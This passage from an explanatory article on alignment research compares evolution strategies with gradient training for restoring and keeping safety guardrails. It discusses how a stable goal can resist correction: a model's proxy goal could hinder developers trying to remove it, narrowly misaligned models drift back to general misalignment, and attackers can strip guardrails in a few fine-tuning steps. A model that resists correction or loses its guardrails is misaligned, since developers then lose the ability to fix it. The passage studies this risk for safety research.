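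The two ES versions differed only in the anchor, so the result suggests that drift got in the way of making the model safer, even though the reward measured safety. One possible reason is that the model was instructed to refuse harmful requests during training but not at test time. The reward therefore never scored the model's behaviour without the instruction, and drift could damage that behaviour without lowering the reward. The test also used different prompts and settings from validation, so the missing instruction may not be the whole explanation.

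Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, had looked at the test prompts during earlier exploratory runs, and used the same AI judge for training and testing. They measured safety straight after training, so their result is evidence that ES can restore guardrails, but it doesn't show whether those guardrails would withstand further fine-tuning by someone else.

### A stable goal is also harder to correct

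A goal that resists disturbance does so whether or not it is a good goal. Fan and colleagues want their model to resist an attacker's fine-tuning, but if a model had picked up a proxy goal during training, the same resistance would hinder a developer trying to remove it. The narrowly misaligned models that returned to general misalignment show how this could look in practice. The developer gets the wanted behaviour only while the extra pressure lasts.

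*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in terms of plasticity, which is how readily a network changes in response to new data. Too little plasticity may stop corrective training from working, and too much may keep alignment from lasting. The paper also cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who argue that alignment is elastic, meaning that models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining, and more strongly as models and their datasets grow. If so, a model's resistance to change tends to preserve what it learned in pretraining, while a developer's later corrections are the most easily undone.

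It is uncertain how easily a misaligned model can be corrected. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The difference in answer length had partly caused the apparent stability, and a similar confound could easily distort a comparison between ES and RL.

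ES may have particular trouble correcting a goal that tolerates weight noise. It learns from differences between offspring, and if they all pursue the same goal, their scores don't indicate which way to move the weights. This stalled ES when Nisioti and colleagues reversed the actions on Acrobot. Latif and colleagues expected the same problem on difficult prompts, where every offspring might answer unsafely, so they gave the model a safety instruction during training to get at least some refusals that ES could reward.

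Gradient training doesn't depend on random noise to find weight changes that alter a goal. The steep directions that let an attacker remove a model's guardrails in ten steps would presumably also let a developer change a bad goal, provided the developer has examples that expose it. In CoinRun, such an example would be a level with the coin somewhere other than the end.
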